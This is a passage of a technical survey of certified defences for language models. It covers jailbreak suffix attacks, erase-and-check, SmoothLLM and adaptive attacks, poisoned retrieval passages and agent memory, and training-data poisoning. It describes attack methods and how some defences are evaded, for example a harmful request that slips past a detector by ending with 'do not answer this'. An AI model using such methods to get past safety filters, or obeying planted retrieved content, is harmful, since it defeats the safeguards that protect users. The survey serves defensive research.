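The evaluation used 2,000 examples from each of three data sets, including GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Every method received the same shortened texts. SelfDenoise, an earlier method, masks words and has a language model fill the gaps. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in replaced words.

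| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the radii on SST-2 are small because the sentences are short and depend on a few emotional words. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because looking up synonyms takes much less compute than having a language model write replacements. It still needs 1,000 noisy copies of each of 2,000 examples, or two million copies per data set before filtering.

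The reported radii measure changes to the shortened text, so they are not certificates for the user's original text. Replacing one word in the original could change which words the language model keeps, and the shortened text might then differ in several places.

CluCERT's synonym step causes another problem. The proof for masking works because hiding a changed word removes every trace of it, and SelfDenoise preserves this property if it fills each gap using only the visible words. CluCERT instead replaces a word with one of its synonyms. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the noisy copies contain synonyms of "polite", so the original and attacked texts no longer produce the same copies. A sound proof would need an overlap condition like SAFER's.

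Wang and colleagues instead multiply the usual limit on the attacker's effect by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which is meant to represent how stable the replacements are. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but the main paper doesn't give the value of γ or explain how to prove that a value is safe. Keeping only the largest group also removes copies that might have received a different answer, so the remaining votes can overstate the clean probability on which the certificate depends.

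## Certificates for jailbreak filters

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A suffix attack adds tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the search for these suffixes with the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm. They tested it on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests, which the studies below also use.

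One defence is a safety detector, a classifier that labels each prompt as harmful or harmless before the chat model answers it. An attacker gains only by getting a harmful prompt labelled harmless, so a certificate needs to cover only harmful prompts.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs a detector on the prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the detector again after each erasure, until it has erased d tokens. The procedure flags the prompt if the detector flags the full prompt or any shortened version.

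The proof takes two lines:

1. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request P, one of the remainders is exactly P.
2. If the detector flags P, the procedure therefore flags the attacked prompt.

The proof holds for any detector and any way of finding the suffix. It also makes certified accuracy easy to measure, because the procedure certifiably flags at least the share of harmful requests that the detector flags without an attack. Kumar and colleagues prompted Llama 2, a chat model, to classify requests, and it flagged 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. They also trained a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, for the same task, and it flagged all 120 of its test requests. With only 120 requests, the true rate could be as low as about 97.5% at 95% confidence.

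The same argument covers tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, as long as the procedure tries every erasure that could undo the attack. The table shows the number of checks for a received prompt of 30 tokens.

| What the attacker may add | What the procedure erases | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 411 |
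| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | Every set of up to 3 tokens | 4,526 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | Every set of up to 6 tokens | 768,212 |

For a suffix, the number of checks is always d + 1. For separate tokens, it grows roughly as the prompt's length to the power d. The length includes the attacker's tokens, so a 30-token request with three added tokens has length 33 and needs 6,018 checks when d = 3. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, covering six separate tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single block of up to 30 tokens.

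A larger d never lowers the certified detection rate, but it increases running time. It also raises the risk of false alarms, because a single mistake on any remainder blocks a harmless prompt. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might look dangerous once its last few words are gone. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of remainders independently, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts.

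False alarms were much rarer than that in the experiments. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data, and with DistilBERT the procedure still passed 99.2% of harmless prompts when it erased up to six separate tokens. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the procedure checked more remainders. The harmless test prompts came from ChatGPT, so the false-alarm rate on real users' prompts could differ.

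When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT on its own, adding 12 tokens reduced its detection rate for harmful requests from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check, the same classifier is certified to flag every one of those requests.

A faster version checks only a random 30% of the remainders. It flagged more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it has no certificate. The sample includes the remainder that equals the original request only 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from remainders that still held part of the suffix or had lost part of the request. A stronger attack could try to make the detector miss those remainders as well.

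Erase-and-check has no guarantee for a request that the attacker rewords, since erasing tokens cannot restore the original. Its threat model is also defined in terms of tokens, not characters. If an attacker types extra letters directly after the last word, the tokeniser may merge them with that word into different tokens, and erasing whole tokens may no longer recover the request.

### A vote over altered prompts

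*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects the chat model itself. The researchers had noticed that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix usually made the attack fail. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen reply from the majority.

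If each copy gives a safe reply with probability α, the probability that the program returns a safe reply is

**Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.**

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the probability of a safe reply is 99.4%. The formula counts a five–five tie as safe, as the program does. Requiring at least six safe replies would lower the probability to 96.7%. Voting helps only if most copies are safe to begin with. If α is 0.4, two copies give a safe reply 64% of the time, but ten copies do so only 37% of the time.

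In the experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to the chat model Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacements, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. In another attack, PAIR, one language model rewrites a request in ordinary language until another complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The changes also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this loss with a variant that answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. It matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test, and they report similar robustness. That robustness is hard to reconcile with the rule as they describe it, because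 the model would still give a jailbroken reply if an attack worked on the original prompt but failed on just one copy.

### An assumption about the attacker

The voting formula becomes a guarantee only if α is known for the attacked prompt. Robey and colleagues derive α by assuming the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Under this assumption, α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

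In the paper's example, the average prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, an average of about nine fall in the suffix. The table shows how the result depends on k, assuming a 100-character alphabet and ten copies of the prompt.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Probability that one copy is safe (α) | Probability of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|
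| 5 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

The defence is the same in every row, but the guarantee falls from 99% to almost nothing if an attacker finds a suffix that survives eleven changes instead of seven. The defender can't tell from an incoming prompt which kind of suffix it contains. The guarantee holds only for suffixes already known to be fragile, whereas a certificate has to hold for every input in S(x).

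The assumption also treats the request itself as unchanged, although SmoothLLM changes characters there too. Robey and colleagues describe it as a simplifying assumption supported by their measurements. Those measurements cover only suffixes that GCG produced, so they don't show that the assumption holds for other attacks.

### Measuring how often attacks survive

Two years later, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. Using GCG and PAIR against Llama 2 and Vicuna, they found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve

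**success rate after k changes = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.**

The curve levels off at 1.3%, so no value of k satisfies the original assumption. A weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-unstable, allows an attack to still succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The new lower limit on α is (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k of the changes fall in the suffix. Setting ε to zero gives the original assumption.

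In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%. The curve falls below 5% at k = 5.5, so the organisation sets k to 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 changes, α is then at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of a safe reply, but by their formula two copies give 99.5% and ten give more than 99.99%.

Those high figures depend on treating an average over many attacks as a property of each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after any number of changes and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The measured ε is 5%, as in the worked case. But every altered copy of a prompt with a resistant suffix still jailbreaks the model, so voting never stops those attacks, and the defence succeeds about 95% of the time however many copies it uses. To justify the higher figures, a defender would need to know that ε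 is at most 5% for each suffix.

The revision therefore makes the assumption more realistic but doesn't remove it. The value of ε comes from particular attacks on particular models, and a new attack can have a higher one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that PAIR needs a larger k than GCG for the same ε, and that their curves may not hold beyond the combinations they tested, which all used models with 7 billion parameters. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt the suffix to the random changes during a query. Their result forecasts how well SmoothLLM will do against attacks like those already measured, which is useful for choosing settings, but it is not a certificate in the sense of a proof over a stated set of inputs.

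### When the attacker knows the defence

Chen and colleagues tested how much defences depend on the attacker not knowing the model or the defence. Their attack had full access to both, and they ran it on three chat models with 50 AdvBench requests. Four of the defences were deterministic. One was a filter that rejected improbable text, and the other three added safety instructions or examples to the prompt.

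The table gives the percentage of attacked requests that the models refused. For the deterministic defences, it shows the range over all four.

| Model | Deterministic defences | Random replacement | Random masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0–2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

Only one of the twelve deterministic combinations refused anything. The same defences had looked strong when the same attack optimised suffixes against the undefended model. The filter on Vicuna stopped 98% of those suffixes. Real attackers often lack full access, so these defences may still be useful, but their success against an uninformed attacker is weak evidence of how they perform in the worst case.

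The three randomised defences did much better, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as evidence of robustness. Random changes make it hard to tell whether an attack is making progress, much as the useless gradients did in the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Better attacks exist. When Chen and colleagues ended a harmful request with a simple instruction not to answer the question, their masked detector labelled the prompt safe.

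The refusal rates also come from a program that looks for fixed phrases. Robey and colleagues found that models sometimes answer heavily altered prompts by saying that the words make no sense, and several judges count such replies as jailbreaks. Some of the attacks counted as successful against SmoothLLM may have produced only replies like these.

### Certifying a detector with a very low threshold

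To get a lower bound, Chen and colleagues certified smoothed detectors. The method has three steps:

1. Change each token of the prompt with probability β, by masking it or replacing it with a random token.
2. Use a diffusion language model, trained to restore corrupted text, to repair the result.
3. Ask a chat model whether the repaired prompt is safe or unsafe, telling it to answer "safe" when in doubt.

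The smoothed detector's score is the share of noisy copies that the detector labels unsafe. The certificate uses the knapsack calculation for random masking and replacement, so it requires only the clean probability p_A and no assumption about how the attacker works. Each certificate used a million noisy copies and a 99% confidence limit on p_A. Certifying every combination of detector and noise took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

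The table below gives the average certified radii over 50 AdvBench requests, with β at 0.1. The last column is for the detector with SmoothLLM's character noise, which gives it a certificate without the k-unstable assumption.

| Detector | Random replacement, in tokens | Masking, in tokens | SmoothLLM noise, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
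| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

A GPT-4o detector provably keeps flagging an average request after an attacker replaces any two tokens, but only because it flags a prompt when as few as about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies (4.6 × 10⁻⁵) look unsafe. Image and text classifiers usually require a majority of the copies to agree.

The masking formula shows why the threshold has to be so low. After d replacements, the guaranteed score is p_A − (1 − βᵈ). Even when p_A is 1, this is only βᵈ, or 0.1 for one replaced token and 0.01 for two. If p_A is 0.9995 and the attacker replaces three tokens, the certificate guarantees only that at least 5 in 10,000 noisy copies still look unsafe. That score is well above the chosen threshold, but a majority vote at that score would let the prompt through.

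Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius for other thresholds, using masking with Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o as detectors. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows at β = 0.1 when p_A is just below 1.

| Flagging threshold | Average certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1 |
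| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average p_A was 0.951 in every row, so the detectors themselves were equally accurate throughout. The threshold alone reduces the radius to zero.

Such a low threshold risks blocking harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues chose it using a set of harmless prompts, making 100,000 noisy copies of each. The detector flagged none of the copies. For each prompt separately, the 99% upper limit on the true rate at which the detector flags its noisy copies is therefore 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They had no separate test set, so they make no claim about the false-alarm rate on other prompts.

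A deployed detector would also need many copies of every prompt to apply the threshold. If an attack lowers the score to just above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a sample of 10,000 copies contains no flagged copy 63% of the time. Erase-and-check also flags a prompt if a single variant is suspicious, but it needs only 21 checks for a 20-token suffix.

### Limits from meaning and from uniform noise

Some requests stop being harmful after very few changes. Replacing "bomb" with "shed" in "How do I build a bomb?" makes the question harmless, and a detector that still flags it is wrong. If at least K tokens must be changed to remove the harmful meaning, a correct detector can have a radius of at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound, and it is zero for the bomb question because changing one word is enough.

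They estimated K for each of the 50 requests themselves, with no second group of annotators to check the estimates. The bound averaged 2.12 tokens. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is close to this, so there is little room for improvement on short requests.

A certificate can exceed the Human Bound if the detector is wrong. When GPT-4o also repaired the masked text, the average radius with Llama 3 as the detector rose to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from its context even after the harmful words are gone. The detector then keeps flagging prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful, so the larger radius is partly due to false alarms.

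The second limit comes from noise that treats all tokens alike. As with masked film reviews, p_A can be at most 1 − βᴷ, and putting that maximum into the certificate gives what Chen and colleagues call the Bayesian Bound. The limit helps explain why the heavy masking that worked for news topics doesn't work for harmful requests. The average masking radius with Llama 3 fell from 1.82 to 0.12 when β rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

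Each request was repeated several times to test the effect of longer prompts. The table gives average radii for Llama 3 with random replacement, and the Bayesian Bound uses β = 0.25.

| Copies of the request | Radius, β = 0.1 | Radius, β = 0.25 | Bayesian Bound | Human Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.82 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
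| 5 | 3.94 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

Making five copies of a request harmless takes many more changes, so the Human Bound rises to 14.60. The Bayesian Bound rises to only 7.96, and at β = 0.1 the certificates stop just below 4, the largest radius the threshold allows. Most of the gap on longer prompts therefore comes from the noise and the threshold, and a better detector could not close it. Repeating a sentence is an artificial way to lengthen a prompt, so natural long prompts may behave differently.

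Noise that left the important tokens unchanged could raise the limit, but it would make the proof harder, because the attacker's changes could also affect which tokens the program marks as important.

### Why the suffix radius does not cover a suffix

Chen and colleagues also report larger radii in their "suffix setting". With Llama 3 as the detector and β at 0.25, the average radius is 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. These averages do not mean that the detector withstands every six-token suffix.

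In this setting, the program leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, appends 20 repetitions of a padding string, and adds noise to everything after the tenth token. The certificate covers replacements within that noisy region. The proof only compares texts of the same length, so it does not cover a real suffix, which makes the prompt longer. The suffixes in the attack experiments had 20 tokens, about three times the certified number of replacements.

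A certificate for suffixes has to hold at every suffix length up to its limit, d. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It removes any two-token suffix, but if the suffix is one token long, it also deletes the last token of the request. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because it tries erasing every number of tokens from zero to d.

More noise makes the suffix radius grow without limit. At β = 1, the program changes every token after the tenth, so nothing an attacker writes there can affect the detector. But the detector can then recognise a harmful request only if its first ten tokens look harmful, and it ignores any later words that change the meaning. If someone follows a dangerous question with "Do not answer this", the whole prompt may be harmless, but both this detector and erase-and-check will always flag it if they flag the question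 alone.

The knapsack bound is the tightest that p_A alone allows, so Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how often the detector flags noisy copies of several reference texts instead of one. Each measurement would add a constraint and rule out some of the worst-case detectors that now limit the certificate. Computing the bound would then require solving a linear programme with a variable for every possible noisy text, and they leave open how to do this efficiently.

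## Certificates for generated text and retrieved documents

A safety detector makes one decision per prompt, but a chat model makes hundreds per reply, one for each token. Methods that certify a single label do not work for generated replies, for three reasons.

A majority vote works only if the same answer recurs. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and noisy copies of a prompt rarely produce the same one twice. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as votes for different answers, although both name the same mountain. If every copy produces a different reply, none wins a majority and smoothing cannot give a certificate.

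Certifying one token at a time avoids this, but each token depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a certificate for one token assumes all earlier tokens stay the same. If an attack changes the third token, the certificates for later tokens no longer apply. Proving that a reply cannot change therefore requires a certificate for every token. If each token independently had a 99% chance of getting one, about 0.7% of 500-token replies would be fully certified.

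Sampling errors also add up. Suppose a verifier certifies 500 tokens by randomised smoothing, each with a failure probability α of 0.001. The probability that at least one certificate is wrong is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

**P(at least one wrong certificate) ≤ 500 × 0.001 = 0.5.**

This union bound holds however the errors are related. If they were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. To lower the joint bound to 0.001, the verifier must set α to 0.000002 for each token. When all noisy copies agree, this takes only about 1.9 times as many copies per token. Repeating the procedure 500 times adds far more computation. Starting from the usual 100,000 copies per label, one reply would need about 95 million model runs.

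### Voting on a judge's verdict

One way out is to certify a verdict on the reply instead of its wording. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, do this for models that take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. In the attack they defend against, small changes to an image make the model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Their program works in four steps:

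1. Add Gaussian noise to the image many times, leaving the text prompt unchanged.
2. Generate a reply for each noisy image.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to label each reply harmful or harmless.
4. Take the majority label and compute the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), as for an image classifier.

The model and the judge together form a base classifier with two labels, so the Gaussian theorem applies unchanged. The theorem guarantees only the majority verdict, so individual replies can still be harmful. The smoothed system outputs a verdict rather than a reply, so a developer still has to decide which reply to show.

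The judge can be wrong too. If it mislabels a share ε of replies in each direction, the true share of harmless replies is

**p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),**

where q is the share that the judge labels harmless. With q at 0.9 and ε at 0.05, p is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues also show that when ε is unknown but below one half, q itself is a safe lower limit on p as long as q exceeds one half.

Both results require the judge to make the two kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose only 40% of replies are harmless, and the judge labels all of those correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 52% of replies harmless, and with enough samples the program certifies "harmless" for a model that mostly gives harmful replies. Learned judges have weaknesses that an attacker can search for, so equal error rates are a strong assumption.

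The same method covers a robot that chooses from a fixed list of commands, treating each command as a label. For open-ended answers, Seferis and colleagues propose having a language model compare each new answer with the earlier ones and merge those that mean the same. This is harder to justify because the smoothing theorem requires the base model's label for each noisy image to be fixed in advance, and here the label is the answer's group, which depends on which answers came first.

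They tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the judge. They estimate that the average radius from n noisy images is approximately 1 − 1.64z/√n times the radius from unlimited sampling, where z is about 3.3 at an α of 0.001. For 100 images this gives 46%. In the experiments, 100 images gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. Using 100 images took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, and using 1,000 took 38 seconds. Some requests could not be certified because the model mostly complied with them even without an attack. The certificates cover only changes to the image, so they do not apply if an attacker can also reword the request.

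### Comparing a reply with a small specialist model

A company that runs a health chatbot may want a guarantee that nobody can get it to explain tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of an unwanted reply for every possible prompt. The set S(x) then contains all texts of any length, which makes it far larger than in any certificate for a classifier.

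Their method, VALID, pairs a large language model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text from the permitted domain. G assigns a probability to the reply without seeing the prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. For a prompt x, the program does the following:

1. Sample a reply y from L, and count its tokens, N.
2. Return y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where k is a fixed threshold.
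3. Otherwise try again, up to T times in total, and abstain if every attempt fails.

The proof is short. The program can return y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt returns y with at most that probability. Adding up T attempts gives

**P(the program returns y) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x.**

Suppose k is 5 and T is 1. G might assign a probability of 0.001 to each token of a ten-token reply about tax fraud. The bound is then (32 × 0.001)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. For a ten-token medical answer at 0.05 per token, the bound is about 110. Probabilities never exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit the medical answer, which is what a deployer wants for legitimate answers.

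The guarantee applies to one exact wording at a time. The chance of getting any reply about tax fraud is the sum of the chances of every such reply, and there are far too many to list. Emde and colleagues therefore use the largest single bound, ε, and estimate it from a finite set of off-topic texts. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one reply from that set per year. This calculation works for a single reply, but a set of 1,000 replies, each with a bound of 10⁻⁹, could produce about 300 incidents a year.

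Their medical test used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as L. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained from scratch on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The off-topic texts were general-knowledge questions and answers. When k was set so that the program rejected 10% of legitimate answers, at least 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. The same was true when the permitted domain was Shakespeare's plays or computer science news.

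Tighter bounds make the chatbot less useful because the filter rejects more correct answers. The table shows the PubMedQA score, which counts a question only if L chooses the right option and the filter accepts the reference answer.

| Largest bound on any off-topic test text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, it can't reject an answer that suits one question but not another. A tax chatbot's guide would accept "Once a year" as an answer to "How often is a tax report due?", but also as an answer to "How often should I shower?". The guide is also too small to distinguish reliably between similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine, but it can't guarantee that the medical advice is safe.

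### Answering from each passage separately

Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. One planted page claiming that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain can then change the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) limit this influence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with RobustRAG, a method that runs the model on each passage separately and combines the answers. They assume the attacker can write anything in a limited number of passages.

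When the possible answers form a short list, a vote is enough. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker plants two, which push out the two lowest-ranked genuine ones. The attacker can then add two votes to any answer, so the leading answer is safe if it leads by more than two votes among the eight remaining genuine passages. In the table, passages that don't answer the question don't count as votes.

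| Genuine votes | Worst result after two planted votes | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Everest 6, K2 2 | Everest 6, K2 4 | yes |
| Everest 5, K2 3 | Everest 5, K2 5 | no |
| Everest 3, no answer 5 | Everest 3, Fuji 2 | yes |

An attacker who can rewrite two genuine passages is stronger, because each rewritten passage takes a vote from the leader and gives one to a rival. The leader must then be ahead by more than four votes among all ten passages.

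For free text, one version of RobustRAG votes on keywords. It extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then answers the question again using only the surviving keywords. With a threshold of three and two planted passages, a word always survives if it appears in at least three genuine answers and never survives if it appears in none. The attacker can decide whether a word that appears in one or two genuine answers survives. The verifier runs the model on every combination of these words and takes the worst final answer, but it doesn't attempt this if there are more than about 15 such words.

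This proof holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of planted passages. In the short-answer experiments, the threshold was a fifth of the number of passages that yielded an answer, up to a maximum of three. If four genuine passages and one planted passage yield answers, the threshold is one, so "Fuji" survives even if it appears only in the planted answer. The printed certification procedure considers only words from genuine answers, so it would miss this attack unless the program adds a check.

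The other version combines the passages at every token. It adds up the next-token probabilities from all the separate runs and compares the two highest totals. If the lead exceeds a threshold η, it chooses the leading token. Otherwise it chooses the token that the model predicts without any passages. A planted passage can change a token's total by at most 1, which leaves three possibilities when η is 4 and there is one planted passage:

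- If the lead among genuine passages is above 5, the leading token always wins.
- If the lead is above 3 but not above 5, the attacker can choose between the leading token and the no-passage token.
- If the lead is above 0 but at most 3, the no-passage token always wins.

The verifier follows both branches whenever the attacker has a choice, which produces a tree of every reply the attack can cause. It recalculates the probabilities after each possible beginning, so the proof accounts for how each token depends on earlier ones. It also uses no random sampling, so there are no failure probabilities to add up. But the tree can become too large to score. In some biography tests, Xiang and colleagues scored a sample of 100 possible replies, so those results are estimates rather than certificates.

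The table shows results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of them planted. For question answering, it gives the percentage of 100 questions for which the reply contains the reference answer. For biographies, it gives a judge model's score out of 100, averaged over biographies of 50 people.

| Task | Method | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
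| Multiple choice | Vote | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| RealtimeQA, recent news | Keywords | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Natural Questions | Tokens | 57.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Biographies | Tokens, η = 4 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

On RealtimeQA, hiding malicious instructions in one passage reduced the accuracy of ordinary retrieval to 1%, while the keyword method stayed at 64%. If the threshold problem did not affect the certified figure of 34%, the keyword method's worst-case accuracy on these questions is therefore between 34% and 64%.

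RobustRAG fails on questions that require combining several passages, because each run of the model uses only one. Giving each run more passages reduces these failures, but one planted passage then corrupts a larger share of the vote. Replies took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary retrieval. The certified figures are for a test set, where the verifier has the genuine passages and the right answers. For a live query, the system can't determine whether the retrieved passages are genuine.

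### Poisoned agent memory

Some AI agents save notes from past conversations and retrieve them for later users. An attacker can plant a false memory just by talking to the agent. *SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) has two defences against false memories. The first attaches a cryptographic signature to every memory that the agent saves through its normal route and discards unsigned memories at retrieval. This blocks memories that an attacker writes directly to the database, as long as the signing key stays secret.

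A false memory that an ordinary user plants through conversation does get a signature. The second defence therefore retrieves 20 memories, draws five at random, and generates an answer from those five. It repeats this five times, and a judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The program returns an answer with the most common label.

With one poisoned memory among the 20, each draw includes it with probability ¼. If the attacker needs at least three of the five runs, the probability of success is at most

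**10(¼)³(¾)² + 5(¼)⁴(¾) + (¼)⁵ = 10.4%.**

The bound rises to 40.2% with two poisoned memories and 68.4% with three. It also assumes malicious answers need a majority, but the program picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither. If ties go to the attacker, two poisoned draws can be enough, and the bound becomes 36.7%.

The 10.4% limits the chance that an attack succeeds on a single query, whereas α in randomised smoothing limits the chance that a certificate is wrong. If ten users ask the same question and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one malicious answer can be as high as about two thirds under this bound.

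With the defence, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials on invented company policies with 20 genuine memories in the store, compared with at least 93% without the defence in tests on a smaller store. When the attacker planted the false memory by talking to the agent, the defence cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, and each question needed ten model calls instead of one. The defence also depends heavily on its judge, which can't determine from the question and answer alone whether a company's true expense limit is $5,000 or $50,000.

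### Poisoned training data

The same voting argument works when the attacker corrupts training examples. Ghitu and Wicker build on Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's method for classifiers. It splits the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its shard, so k poisoned examples can change at most k votes.

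For generated text, the models vote on each token, and Ghitu and Wicker define two properties to certify. Stability means that an attacker cannot change the token. Validity means that an attacker cannot make the models output a particular harmful token or phrase, although harmless changes remain possible. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, certifies validity by finding the fewest votes an attacker must move to make the harmful token win.

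Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets 5, "As" gets 2 and "Sure" gets 1. Moving four votes from "Sorry" to "I" changes the winner, so the token is stable against three poisoned examples. The attacker has to move six votes to make "Sure" win, so the reply is valid against five.

The certified radius for a longer passage is the smallest of the radii for its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens held fixed. This is sound for stability, because an attack must exceed the radius of the first token it changes. For validity, the smallest radius is more conservative than necessary. An attacker has to force every token of the harmful phrase, so the largest radius would also be a sound bound.

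The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained on human preferences about replies, with the data split into 20 shards. In the validity columns, the target is an unsafe reply from the data set.

| Poisoned examples | First token stable | Average stable length, in tokens | Unsafe first token ruled out | Average length with unsafe tokens ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 | 100% | 20.8 |
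| 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 | 99.1% | 19.3 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 | 54.8% | 9.2 |

Even one poisoned example limits stability to about six tokens, or eight with an improved voting rule, which is far too short to certify that a whole reply stays the same. Validity lasts longer because the attacker must gather votes for one chosen token. Ghitu and Wicker report much higher validity figures when one attacker has to corrupt many prompts at once. Those figures need checking, because the same number stands for the prompts the attacker breaks in the printed optimisation and the prompts that survive in the accompanying theorem.

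The strongest result is for an agent that chooses which software tool to call. With 50,000 training examples split into 500 shards, the median certificate held against roughly 250 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before this training. Running all 500 models in turn took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

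These certificates assume that the model was clean before the certified stage of training. They also do not cover attacks through the prompt, so a model with a perfect validity certificate could still be jailbroken.

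## Why verifiers do not reach full-size language models

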